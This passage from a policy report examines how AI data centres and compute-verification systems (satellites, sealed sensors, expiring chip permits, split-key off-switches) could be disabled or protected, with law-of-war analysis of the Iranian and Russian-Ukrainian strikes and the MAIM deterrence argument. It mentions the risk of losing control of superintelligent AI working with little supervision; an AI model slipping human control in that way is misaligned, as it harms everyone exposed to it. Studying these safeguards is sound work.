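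A third independent monitor prevents a single faulty device from shutting the site down with false alarms. The site stops only when at least two of the three monitors report a problem or stop responding.

### Tools for watching a rival

States that limit AI by agreement would need to check on each other, and a state that intended to cheat would have reason to disable the checks. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, compare eight proposals for such agreements. Seven would use on-site inspectors, six satellites, five tamper-proof cameras and four kill switches. Hardly any of this is in place for AI. The table shows what exists and how each tool could be lost.

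| Tool | Status for AI | How it could be lost | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | In use | Cloud, jamming, damage to the satellite | Radar satellites, which see through cloud; satellites with different owners |
| Chip location checks | Nvidia's software in use; legal requirement proposed | Failure of the servers or cables that run the check | Servers in several countries, records of each chip's owner |
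| Network and power measurement | Proposed | Power cut, broken or altered device | Sealed devices with their own batteries |
| Inspections and cameras | Possible now; no treaty requires them | Host expels inspectors or keeps the footage | Agreed deadlines, copies of records stored abroad |
| Staff interviews and whistleblowers | Possible now | Intimidation, too few staff who know | Regular meetings in person |
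| Permits and joint off-switches | Proposed | Failure of the system that issues permits | Backup issuers, split keys |

Satellites are the most robust monitoring method because they need nothing from the host. They reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Project Rainier is about 100 times that size, so losing one satellite would hardly hide it. According to Epoch AI figures cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, researchers traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. The rest included about 1.1 million attributed to China and 3.4 million held by smaller companies or unknown owners.

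Satellites also cannot show what the chips are computing. To check this, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checks. One relies on security features inside the chips. Two rely on separate devices that either record samples of the data passing between chips or measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. The working paper draws on 18 expert interviews and had not been formally peer reviewed. Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect the technical layers to be open to circumvention until substantial further research is done.

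A state can add separate devices to equipment that is already running, which gives them a practical advantage over features built into the chips. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the built-in security of chips from leading companies, and replacing 4 million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Measuring each chip separately would mean making and installing millions of sensors. Using one sensor for each 72-chip rack would reduce the number to about 56,000, but the results would be less precise.

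Each side would worry that the other's sensors were built for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple, open design, take apart random samples, and keep the devices off the internet so that nobody can send a harmful command to all of them at once. But a device with no outside connection can't raise an alarm when it fails. A one-way link, like the data diodes in RAND's design for secure data centres, could send out a short status message while blocking all incoming data.

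*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for another such device, which would sit at the edge of a cluster and record its traffic for later checking.

People who could report a secret AI project are harder to disable than sensors. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to its Gemini models, so a large secret project would need many people to keep quiet. This protection will weaken if AI takes over more of the research. Inspections also need no new technology, but they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

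The six layers fail independently when the cause is technical, but a political decision can disable several at once. If a government ends cooperation, the inspectors, sensors and interviews are all lost on the same day. If each layer independently had a 50% chance of catching a violation, all six together would miss it only 1.6% of the time. Intelligence agencies and secret whistleblowers alone would miss it 25% of the time.

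### Tamper evidence

It is very difficult to make a device that nobody can open, but easier to make one that shows whether it has been opened. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, has long relied on such tamper-evident seals and cameras.

AI inspectors could not simply buy IAEA-grade cameras, which are not sold commercially, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). The best ordinary substitute its researchers found has a security chip and digital certificates, but they could not confirm that it records the time and place in the footage. Without that record, an inspector can't be sure when or where the footage was filmed.

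A seal also reveals tampering only when someone inspects it. If inspectors visit every 90 days, they will discover a broken seal 45 days late on average. Live monitoring is faster because a sensor can send a digitally signed message every minute, and a missing message serves as an alarm. However, an accidental cable fault can also stop the messages. With both methods in place, overseers can respond to a missing message by visiting the site and checking the seal to see whether anyone touched the device.

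Checking for tampering need not be very intrusive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors could check only randomly chosen chips or racks for interference with the remote monitors, so the host would not have to show them the rest of the building. Similar checks could begin at the factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists inspectors, cameras and staff interviews at chip plants, along with records of every chip transfer along the supply chain.

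### Permits that expire

Under a permit system, a chip stops by itself unless it receives permission to continue, so the overseer doesn't have to send an order to stop, as with a usual kill switch. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a design in which the regulator signs each permit with its private key and ties it to one chip. When the chip starts up, it checks the signature and its own identity number. It then counts the work it does and halts when it has used up its allowance and has no valid permit left. This is still a proposal, and most chips now in use would need new firmware or replacement.

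Suppose a permit lasts 30 days and a training run takes 90. A company that breaks the rules and is refused a renewal can continue for at most 30 days, a third of its run. But an attacker who blocks all renewals also stops every honest user within 30 days. As with the operating licences proposed for exported chips, a shorter term helps both the overseer and a saboteur. The table shows both effects, assuming that chips renew on evenly spread dates and that engineers need ten days to restore the permit system after an attack.

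| Length of permit | Most a rule-breaker can still complete of a 90-day run | Honest chips stopped by day 10 of an attack | Honest computing lost over the ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1% | 100% | 95% |
| 7 days | 8% | 100% | 65% |
| 30 days | 33% | 33% | 17% |
| 90 days | 100% | 11% | 6% |

The second column counts days from the refusal, not from the start of the violation. If the overseer takes 20 days to notice a forbidden run, the rule-breaker gets up to 50 days in total with 30-day permits and up to 27 with weekly ones. Once permits last about a week, better detection helps the overseer more than shortening them further.

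The 2024 design recommends storing several spare permits on each chip to avoid needless interruptions, but a rule-breaker can use the spares too. A chip with a 30-day permit and two spares can run for as long as a chip with a 90-day permit. The reserve is therefore safer outside the user's control. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping backup permit-issuing chips in highly secure locations, and couriers could also deliver permits on physical media if the network is down.

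Measuring chip allowances in computation instead of days helps the overseer. A training run keeps its chips busy almost all the time, while a chip that serves users half the day would take twice as long to use up the same allowance. An attack on the permit system would therefore stop training before it stopped many ordinary services.

The chip could also slow down instead of stopping, an option that *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) mentions. At a fifth of normal speed, a forbidden run with 60 days left would take 300 days to finish, which gives the overseer more time to find the site. The slowdown would help much less if the run had only a few days left. An honest company could keep its most important services going at the reduced speed.

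### Joint off-switches

Governments may be more willing to accept a shutdown system if no rival controls it alone, as the United States would if it built its own off switch into exported chips. No jointly controlled shutdown system exists. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses the term "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means of halting AI development on demand. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours such a halt, but they argue that even people who do not want a halt should want the ability to impose one.

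Shared custody of keys is the main technical safeguard. If n parties hold keys and a permit needs signatures from any m of them, renewals can continue as long as no more than n − m holders are unavailable or refuse to sign. An attacker would need to steal m keys to forge a permit.

| Signatures needed | Holders who can drop out | Holders needed to block renewals | Stolen keys needed to forge a permit |
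|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 of 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

If the United States and China were the only holders of the signing keys and both had to sign, either could shut down all the licensed chips, including the other's, by refusing to sign. If one signature were enough, each could keep renewing its own licenses, so the system would restrain neither. Requiring two of three signatures avoids both problems but gives the third holder the deciding vote whenever the two powers disagree. It is hard to think of a third party that Washington and Beijing would both trust with that vote.

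*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a central authority that would renew permits and so hold a "pause button" for AI. Baker and colleagues warn that such controls could be abused, and mention requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. They also describe a weaker version in which each state issues permits for its own chips and the other side sees every permit. This removes the fear of a hostile shutdown. A state could still issue itself permits that violate the agreement, but the other side would see it happen.

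Cutting the power is a crude alternative that needs no keys. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if a state gathers its chips into monitored sites, the operator can do this at each site from a single point. They treat complete shutdown as a reliable last resort. But that point is also an attractive target, so the control room would need the same protection as the substation.

### The 1972 clauses against interference

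In the 1960s the Soviet Union refused to let foreign inspectors onto its military sites, which held up arms control for years. The solution was for the United States and the Soviet Union to monitor each other from outside, mainly with satellites. In May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements that relied on this monitoring. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles.

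Article XII of the ABM Treaty and Article V of the Interim Agreement contain the same three rules in nearly identical words. Each side may use its "national technical means of verification", which include satellites, to check compliance, provided it respects international law. Neither side may interfere with the other's means. Neither may deliberately conceal anything in a way that impedes these checks, although neither has to change its current construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices.

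The treaty also set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments could privately raise doubts about compliance, including cases of unintended interference. There, the Americans complained about increasing Soviet concealment, and the Soviets complained about the shelters that American crews put up over missile silos during construction. The United States eventually made the shelters smaller. Neither side treated the dispute as grounds for leaving the agreements.

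The clauses in the 1972 agreements protected monitoring that both sides already had, so they were easy to accept. States also already have satellites that can count data centres, so they could ban interference with them before agreeing to any limit on AI itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) borrows the ABM wording for a draft treaty led by the United States and China. The draft goes much further than the 1972 agreements. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, which is less than several current models used, and would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also calls for transparency into data centres, as one of the conditions for a stable MAIM standoff.

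A ban on concealing data centres would conflict with some of the measures that protect them from drones. Camouflage and underground halls, which Russia now recommends, make data centres harder to hit but also harder to count. An exception for existing construction practices, like the one in the 1972 US-Soviet arms agreements, would excuse a company that had always built this way, but not one that began hiding its cooling equipment after signing. Negotiators could allow underground sites if the owner declared them and left the chillers visible, since researchers estimate computing power largely from cooling equipment.

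### North Korea and Iran

Nuclear inspectors have twice lost much of their monitoring equipment because a government wanted them to see less. In December 2002 North Korea cut the IAEA's seals at its Yongbyon nuclear complex, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. The seals had covered about 8,000 spent fuel rods, which held enough plutonium for several bombs. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in February the IAEA's board reported it to the UN Security Council.

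The Council imposed no sanctions over the broken seals. North Korea said it had finished extracting the plutonium by the middle of that year, and it tested its first nuclear device in October 2006. The Council imposed sanctions within days of the test. After a partial return, inspectors had to leave again in April 2009, and North Korea conducted a second test less than six weeks later.

The seals and cameras worked in 2002, since the IAEA knew almost at once that it could no longer monitor the fuel rods. That warning gave other governments nearly four years to act between North Korea breaking the seals and testing a bomb, but they had no agreed response.

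Iran restricted IAEA inspectors gradually. In February 2021 it stopped applying the extra monitoring it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal. Cameras continued recording, but Iran kept the footage and promised to hand it over only if the United States lifted sanctions. That June, an attack on a centrifuge-parts workshop at Karaj destroyed one IAEA camera and damaged another. Iran removed all four cameras from the site, and the IAEA could not account for the recordings from the destroyed one. In June 2022, after the IAEA's board criticised it, Iran removed 27 cameras from several sites.

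Inspectors could still visit Iran's enrichment plants and measure its uranium, but the IAEA concluded that it had permanently lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had made. On 12 June 2025 its board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, mainly over unexplained nuclear material at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined the attack nine days later. Iran then suspended cooperation. In the following months, inspectors could not confirm the whereabouts of more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade.

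It is hard to say how much the missing cameras contributed to the decision to attack, because Israel had wanted to stop the programme for years. The clearer lesson is that recordings kept by the inspected state offer little protection, since it can withhold them when relations break down. A hash sent abroad every day would reveal later changes to the footage but could not replace withheld footage. An AI treaty would need encrypted copies of the logs in a third country, with the keys split between the parties.

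A gap in AI monitoring would also be harder to repair than a gap in nuclear monitoring. Inspectors who return to an enrichment plant can weigh the uranium and work out roughly what they missed, but counting the chips in a data centre would not show them what the chips had computed if there were no logs. A month without monitoring could hide almost half of a typical nine-week training run.

### Whether losing a monitor should count as a violation

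If losing a monitor carries no penalty, a state that plans to cheat can begin by breaking it. Nuclear inspectors already face a milder form of this problem when a country refuses to cooperate. Baker and colleagues note that governments can presume such a country has something to hide, and suggest that an AI agreement could also make refusal itself a procedural violation.

A state that loses its monitoring may not be cheating, because monitors break by accident and other countries can attack them. Iran blamed Israel for the attack that destroyed a monitoring camera at Karaj. Losing monitoring is stronger evidence of cheating when honest states rarely lose theirs. Suppose 2% of states cheat in a given year, and a cheating state has a 50% chance of disabling its monitors. The table gives the chance that a state which has lost its monitoring is cheating.

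| Monitoring system | Chance that an honest state loses it in a year | Chance that a state which has lost it is cheating |
|---|---|---|
| One unreliable monitor | 10% | 9% |
| One reliable monitor | 1% | 51% |
| Two independent reliable monitors | 0.01% | 99% |
| Two independent monitors, plus a 1% chance that an outsider attacks both | 1.01% | 50% |

The inputs are invented, but the pattern holds for a wide range of numbers. Adding a second independent monitor makes a loss of monitoring strong evidence of guilt instead of weak evidence, but most of that gain disappears if an outside saboteur is plausible. Automatically finding guilt would therefore be unfair in many cases, and it would tempt a third country to break the monitors to set two rivals against each other.

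A fairer rule would penalise a state for failing to restore monitoring, not for losing it. The state would have to report the loss within hours, admit inspectors within days and accept a replacement device, and refusing to do so would be the violation. Baker and colleagues describe similar steps for ambiguous findings, starting with a request for clarification, followed by a focused investigation, more intrusive checks and, in an emergency, a precautionary pause of some or all of the state's AI clusters.

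While a monitor was out of action, the chips would have to stay off unless a second monitor was still working. Scher and colleagues' draft follows this principle by requiring states to switch off hardware they cannot adequately verify and let others confirm that it stays off. The drawback is that an outsider could force a pause by attacking the monitors. Spare devices kept on site would shorten the pause, as would inspectors who could arrive within a day or two and watch the power meters themselves.

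## Legal protection and threats of retaliation

Governments and owners can also try to discourage attacks. The law of armed conflict protects most data centres because they are civilian property, but a site can lose that protection if an army uses it. Threats of retaliation are meant to deter attackers who ignore the law, yet few governments have said how they would respond to an attack on a data centre.

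### When a data centre is a lawful target

In war, an attacker may aim only at military objectives. Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, an object qualifies only if it makes "an effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers "a definite military advantage" at the time. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol. Iran, Israel and the United States are not, but lawyers generally regard this test as customary law that binds every state.

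A commercial data centre is not military by nature, so it normally becomes a lawful target through its present use or its "purpose", which means its intended future use. An attacker who cites future use needs reliable evidence of it. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, a July 2026 primer, says that attackers must assess each object separately. Proof that an army uses one Amazon building does not justify a strike on another, and the first building becomes civilian again if the army leaves for good. If in doubt, the attacker must treat the building as civilian.

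Under the prevailing view, if a building holds both a bank's records and servers an army uses to analyse intelligence, the whole building is a military objective, however small the army's share. The attacker must still apply the proportionality rule, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

Lawyers disagree about what counts as harm, and Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt describe two views in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. The United States and Israel treat a data center as one target, so the loss of a bank's servers inside it does not count. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) does count that loss, and would expect the attacker to choose a narrower method if one were feasible, such as hacking only the military servers. Under both views, an attacker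 must consider foreseeable deaths and injuries, such as those that could follow if a hospital loses its computer systems. Inconvenience alone does not count, and it is unsettled whether lost data or service ever does. Most of the harm that customers suffered in the Gulf and Russia may therefore carry little legal weight.

Backups affect whether an attack on a data centre used by both an army and a bank is lawful. If the army can switch to another site, destroying this one brings little military advantage, so less civilian harm is enough to make the attack unlawful. Backups for the bank reduce the harm to civilians, which makes the attack easier to justify. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, argues that backups should not affect the assessment of military advantage. Klonowska and Schmitt agree that a site with backups can still be a military objective,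 but they count the smaller advantage when they weigh it against civilian harm.

The legal protection of an AI site depends heavily on the timing of its military use. The Intercept (2026) asked whether Amazon's Indiana site had become a target because its chips helped to build Claude, which the US military reportedly used against Iran. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, said a site could be targetable if it was currently training a model for use in military operations. Past training is not enough. A site training a general-purpose model that an army might buy later is a harder case. An attacker would need good evidence that the army will use that site or its output, not just a general expectation that armies will want better AI.

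| What the site is doing when attacked | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Running only military systems | Military objective |
| Running army and bank systems in one building | Military objective, subject to proportionality |
| Running only civilian systems, next to a building the army uses | Civilian |
| Doing civilian work after training a model that an army now runs elsewhere | Civilian |
| Adapting a model for current military operations | Probably a military objective |
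| Only earning money that helps to pay for the war | Civilian to most lawyers, but possibly not to the US government |

The last row reflects a long dispute. The US government holds that objects which sustain an enemy's war effort can be targets, including oil that the enemy exports for revenue. Most states reject this, because almost any profitable business could then be a target. The dispute will matter more if AI companies start to provide a large share of a country's income.

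### Iran's stated reason for bombing Amazon

Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain attack was meant "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Klonowska and Schmitt point out that an attacker has to establish a site's role before bombing it. Tech Policy Press reports that Iranian state media also gave a stronger justification, saying that the US military used AI systems such as Claude on Amazon's cloud for intelligence analysis and war simulations.

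The US military uses commercial clouds. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a $9 billion Pentagon contract, and several news organisations reported that American forces used Claude during the Iran campaign. But this doesn't show that military work ran in the buildings Iran hit. US rules require contractors to keep military data in the United States or on American bases unless an official authorises otherwise, and Klonowska and Schmitt know of no such authorisation for the Gulf. They think any military use there would more likely have involved running AI, because a nearby data centre responds faster. That advantage is small for a language model, which takes seconds to write an answer. Amazon declined to comment on Iran's claim.

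RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used the sites. Cloud companies do not publish where each customer's work runs, and they can move it between buildings. RUSI suggests that Iran wanted to scare off investors, impose costs on America's Gulf allies and disrupt daily life. Legally, such economic or psychological pressure is not a military advantage.

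Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, call the Iranian attacks likely war crimes. Klonowska and Schmitt say there is too little public information to judge definitively, but that the strikes were unlawful if no army used or was about to use the sites. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) also finds that the public record does not establish military use. Moffet and Travers's view seems more likely to be right, because sites are presumed civilian in case of doubt and Iran's first explanation implied that it did not know what the sites were for. Evidence that Iran has not published could change that conclusion.

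### Keeping military work on separate sites

States must take feasible precautions to protect their own civilians from attacks. Moffet and Travers argue that this obliges them to keep military computing physically apart from civilian data centres, just as they may not put a munitions factory in a residential area. Klonowska and Schmitt describe three ways to do this. An army can run its own data centre, as South Korea's does. It can use isolated units, such as the self-contained modular data centres that Amazon offers the Pentagon. If it has to share data centres with civilians, it can avoid buildings that hold critical civilian data such as health or banking records.

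Separating military computing from shared clouds is expensive because an army's demand for computing rises and falls. Suppose an army needs 1,000 racks during a major operation but averages 200. On a shared cloud, other customers use the remaining 800 on ordinary days and help pay for them. On its own site, the army must buy all 1,000, or 2,000 if it wants a full backup elsewhere. It may also lose access to the newest chips and software. Israel argues that large technology companies give it capabilities that state-owned data centres could not.

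When a government buys the same commercial product as everyone else, the company may also be unable to distinguish the government's work except at the level of the individual user, according to *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026), a guide by lawyers at the firm Mayer Brown.

A separate military site is also easier to identify as a target. Kalpouzos says a data centre used solely or primarily for military purposes is targetable, so an enemy that identified one could strike it with far less legal difficulty. Microsoft has disclosed the general areas of its Pentagon-only data centres, while Amazon has not. But a military site can be small. A few megawatts would fit into the kind of bunker that Russian companies are now planning, so burying such a site would be far more practical than burying a gigawatt training site.

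Separating military from civilian servers mainly benefits the civilian customers, but the army pays for it. If the attacker follows the ICRC's view, sharing a building with banks makes a strike harder to justify, which gives the army a reason to stay. Moffet and Travers ask whether armies that share buildings with civilians are using them as a "digital shield". If the attacker follows the American and Israeli view, the banks' servers give the army no legal cover, and the banks lose their own protection. On either view, a bank is safer in a building without military customers, but it usually cannot find out who the other customers are.

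Hickey and colleagues advise companies to publicise the civilian nature of their sites and the harm that an attack would cause, because attackers are legally obliged to consider that harm. This might help against a government that wants to obey the law. However, a list of the hospitals and banks that depend on a building would give an attacker that wants disruption a reason to strike it.

### What governments have declared

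Regulations in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States already treat data centres as critical or essential infrastructure, according to RUSI. This status mainly brings security duties and official help. It does not commit a government to retaliate, and it does not make an attack unlawful in war, because whether a site is a military objective does not depend on labels such as "critical".

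A US national security memorandum in October 2024 called the protection of American AI from foreign intelligence services a "top-tier intelligence priority". But Gekker and colleagues find no clear government commitment to protect privately owned AI systems or to impose consequences for attacks on them. An adversary could reasonably conclude that theft or sabotage carries little risk.

Their July 2026 agenda proposes a two-part strategy. A detailed, largely classified document would guide officials on how to respond to different acts, such as theft of model weights, sabotage, supply-chain attacks or coercion of staff. A short public statement based on it, deliberately less specific, would warn adversaries that attacks have consequences. The proposed responses include economic sanctions and diplomatic measures. Independent researchers could begin by drafting principles for proportionate responses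 and listing the legal powers the government already has. Senior officials from the National Security Council, the intelligence agencies and several departments would then have to agree on the policy, and no office is responsible for starting that work.

The division into two parts is meant to address the drawbacks of both precise and vague public promises. A precise promise is easier to believe, but it could force the government to escalate after a minor attack or embarrass it if it did nothing. A vague one leaves room for judgment but invites adversaries to test it. Gekker and colleagues also warn that publicly naming AI assets as strategic could advertise their value and vulnerability.

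### Attribution and credibility

A threat of punishment works only if attacking makes punishment more likely. Let G be what the attacker expects to gain, R the cost of the retaliation to the attacker, p₁ the chance of suffering it after an attack, and p₀ the chance of suffering it anyway. The threat deters when

(p₁ − p₀) × R > G.

The chance p₁ is roughly the chance that the victim identifies the attacker multiplied by the chance that it then responds. The probabilities in the table are invented, but they illustrate how much the circumstances matter.

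| Case | p₁ | p₀ | Retaliation must cost the attacker more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open missile strike between states at peace | 0.9 | 0 | 1.1 times its gain |
| Covert sabotage, with a 60% chance of identification and a 50% chance of a response | 0.3 | 0 | 3.3 times its gain |
| Open strike during a war in which the enemy would probably hit similar sites anyway | 0.9 | 0.7 | 5 times its gain |

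Attribution is the main difficulty with covert attacks. Gekker and colleagues say the US government generally succeeds in identifying who carried out major cyber operations, but finds it harder to offer publicly credible proof. A covertly degraded training run may not even look like an attack, so the threat of punishment is weak protection against that kind of sabotage, though it works better against missiles.

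The government must also threaten a response that it would carry out. In July, President Trump threatened to destroy an Iranian bridge or power plant each time Iran fired at a ship in the Strait of Hormuz. The threat was clear, but the July primer concludes that carrying it out would be unlawful unless each bridge or plant was itself a military objective. Allies may refuse to support an unlawful response, which gives an adversary a reason to doubt the threat.

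Retaliation did not protect Amazon's facilities in the Gulf from further attack. US and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March, which Moffet and Travers describe as a response to the Iranian strikes. SMEX, a digital-rights group based in Beirut, reports that Iranian attacks later in March and in April did further damage to Amazon's facilities in Bahrain. The motive for the Tehran strikes is uncertain. Asia Society attributes a strike on the digital security centre of Iran's Sepah Bank to the bank's alleged ties to the armed forces, but it is unclear whether this was one of the two data centres.

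### Reprisals between Russia and Ukraine

A pro-war Russian blogger known as Art Jockey says Russia and Ukraine had informally treated data centres as off limits until Russia attacked them in September, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow*. If he is right, fear of reprisals may have protected data centres for more than four years of full-scale war. But he is only one commentator, and both armies may have preferred other targets.

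Russia had good reason to fear retaliation. Serhiy Petrenko, who used to run Yandex in Ukraine, estimates that about 80% of Russia's data centres are in and around Moscow, within range of Ukrainian drones. Tetiana Trach of the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, says Russia appears willing to accept the risk. Samuel Bendett of the Center for a New American Security thinks the Russians did not expect events to go so far so fast. A remark by Putin about another kind of target fits Bendett's account better. Meduza's *‘They started it. We’re responding.’ Putin warns Ukraine over strikes* (2026) reports him saying that Russia should probably have anticipated Ukraine's strikes on online retailers' warehouses. An explicit warning from Kyiv might have helped deter Russia, but there is no public sign that it gave one about data centres before September.

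Once the strikes had begun, retaliation did not stop either side. "We hit back," Zelensky said after the first attack on Yandex, as quoted in Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026). Two days later Russia struck data centres in Odesa and Kyiv. On 15 October Putin said of Ukraine, "They started it. They shouldn't have started it." Drones hit VK's site three days later. In December Russia struck a data centre in Dnipro, CNews reports.

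Whether Putin is right about who started it depends on which attack is counted first. After Ukraine's July strikes on the Wildberries warehouses, Russia hit similar Ukrainian businesses. Russia was the first to attack data centres, and Ukraine responded by attacking data centres too. Each side could present its latest attack as a reply, so retaliation in kind more clearly shaped the attacks than limited them.

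Russia may nevertheless have slowed its strikes on data centres. CNews lists five that the Russian defence ministry claimed to have hit in September, in a campaign that began on the 23rd. For all of October, the ministry claimed six strikes on five sites, according to *Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers* (2026), a report by the Russian state media outlet Sputnik. If the September strikes all fell within the campaign, the pace dropped from about one every two days to one every five. Fear of further Ukrainian reprisals could explain the slowdown, but so could a shortage of easy targets or a decision to use the missiles elsewhere. The ministry's claims are also an unreliable count of the strikes.

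In the autumn's clearest example of restraint, Ukraine stopped attacking Russian refineries for two weeks in October, reportedly because Trump demanded it, and then resumed, according to RMF24's *Ukraińcy trafiają tysiąc kilometrów od frontu. Kolejna ciężka noc dla Rosjan*. Zelensky said Ukraine could stop such strikes if the United States supplied missiles for its Patriot air-defence systems. Ukraine depends on the United States for weapons, so it has more to lose by defying Washington than by provoking Russia, which is already bombing it.

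Dispersal seems to have protected Ukraine better than the threat of reprisals did. After Russia damaged a Datagroup data centre in Kyiv on 25 September, the company said it kept all its services running from backup sites, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). Bendett estimates that Russia would have to continuously strike a hundred sites to cut off Ukraine's internet.

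Retaliation is also not a legal defence, because Additional Protocol I forbids its parties to attack civilian objects in reprisal. Each strike is lawful only if the site was a military objective. Russia's defence ministry has published little evidence for its claims that the Ukrainian sites served the armed forces. Joseph Jarnecki of RUSI said the Ukrainian strikes on Yandex probably violated the law too, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers disrupt services in Russia*. Kubo Mačák, a law-of-war specialist, added that hosting propaganda accounts does not by itself make a data centre a lawful target.

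The Russia-Ukraine case is a poor guide to rivals at peace. Russia and Ukraine had already used most of the punishments available to them, so p₀ was high and one more attack added little risk. Between two states at peace, the first missile would start a war, which would do far more harm than the loss of a few data centres. Peaceful rivals are also more likely to use covert sabotage, whereas Russia and Ukraine openly claimed their strikes. A study of attacks also leaves out every case in which deterrence prevented one.

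### Proposals for a norm

No government appears to have proposed a treaty in 2026 specifically against striking data centres. The nearest rule comes from UN working groups, which since 2015 have produced non-binding norms that states should not use cyber operations to damage critical infrastructure serving the public. These norms do not cover attacks with drones or missiles.

UNIDIR suggests using the UN's new Global Mechanism on information technology and international security to discuss norms for infrastructure that serves both civilians and armies. UNIDIR and the UN human rights office are also drafting voluntary guidelines for companies that supply military AI. Agreement on shared sites will be difficult because armies have the most reason to use them and to attack the ones their enemies use.

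The ICRC has a more concrete project, a "digital emblem" that would work like the red cross on hospitals and ambulances, but for computer systems. This cryptographically secured marker would show anyone probing a network that it belongs to a hospital or aid organisation with special protection. An internet standards group began work on it in July 2025, and developers announced a prototype in July 2026. Hickey and colleagues caution that the emblem may not help with shared sites. It could identify a hospital's servers in a commercial data centre, but it would not protect the building from an attacker targeting military servers there.

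## Whether protection makes attack more likely

Protection makes a site harder to disable, so a rival that already fears the site may want to attack before the owner finishes the work. Political scientists call the general problem a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures look threatening to another and prompt it to respond in kind. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) take this concern furthest, arguing that states should deliberately leave their most powerful AI projects open to sabotage.

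### The case for mutual vulnerability

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang set out MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. By superintelligence they mean AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every mental task. They argue that:

- a state that alone controlled superintelligence could develop overwhelming weapons, perhaps including a way to neutralise other countries' nuclear forces;
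- if that state lost control of the system, every other country would be in danger too, so rivals have reason to fear the project whether it goes well or badly;
- rivals can already disable such a project, because it needs enormous sites that everyone can find, its developers guard their software poorly, and only a few factories make its chips;
- a government that expects its rivals to do this will not try to dominate them with AI in the first place.

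The paper describes an escalation ladder of increasingly severe responses to a threatening project. It starts with spying, followed by covert sabotage of training runs, open cyberattacks, and then physical attacks on data centres or their power supply. Governments would discuss these steps beforehand, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to design their successors. They argue that a country that started one could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming advantage. They also argue that the risk of losing control is highest during a recursion, because the AI systems would work with very little supervision.

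*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Delaney, estimates how likely this is by breaking the thesis into three claims, assuming that the United States is ahead. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Together, these give a probability of about 25%. They are one researcher's judgements, and the total is sensitive to them. Lowering each by ten points gives 15%, and raising each by ten points gives 39%.

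### The missile-defence analogy

In the 1960s, many American strategists came to believe that missile defences could make nuclear war more likely. A state that could shoot down most incoming warheads might think it could strike first and survive retaliation. The ABM Treaty of 1972 therefore allowed each side only two defended areas, with up to 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol cut the number of areas to one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang apply the same reasoning to AI. They argue that if a data centre can withstand sabotage, its owner can race for dominance without fear, so rivals should agree to leave such sites exposed.

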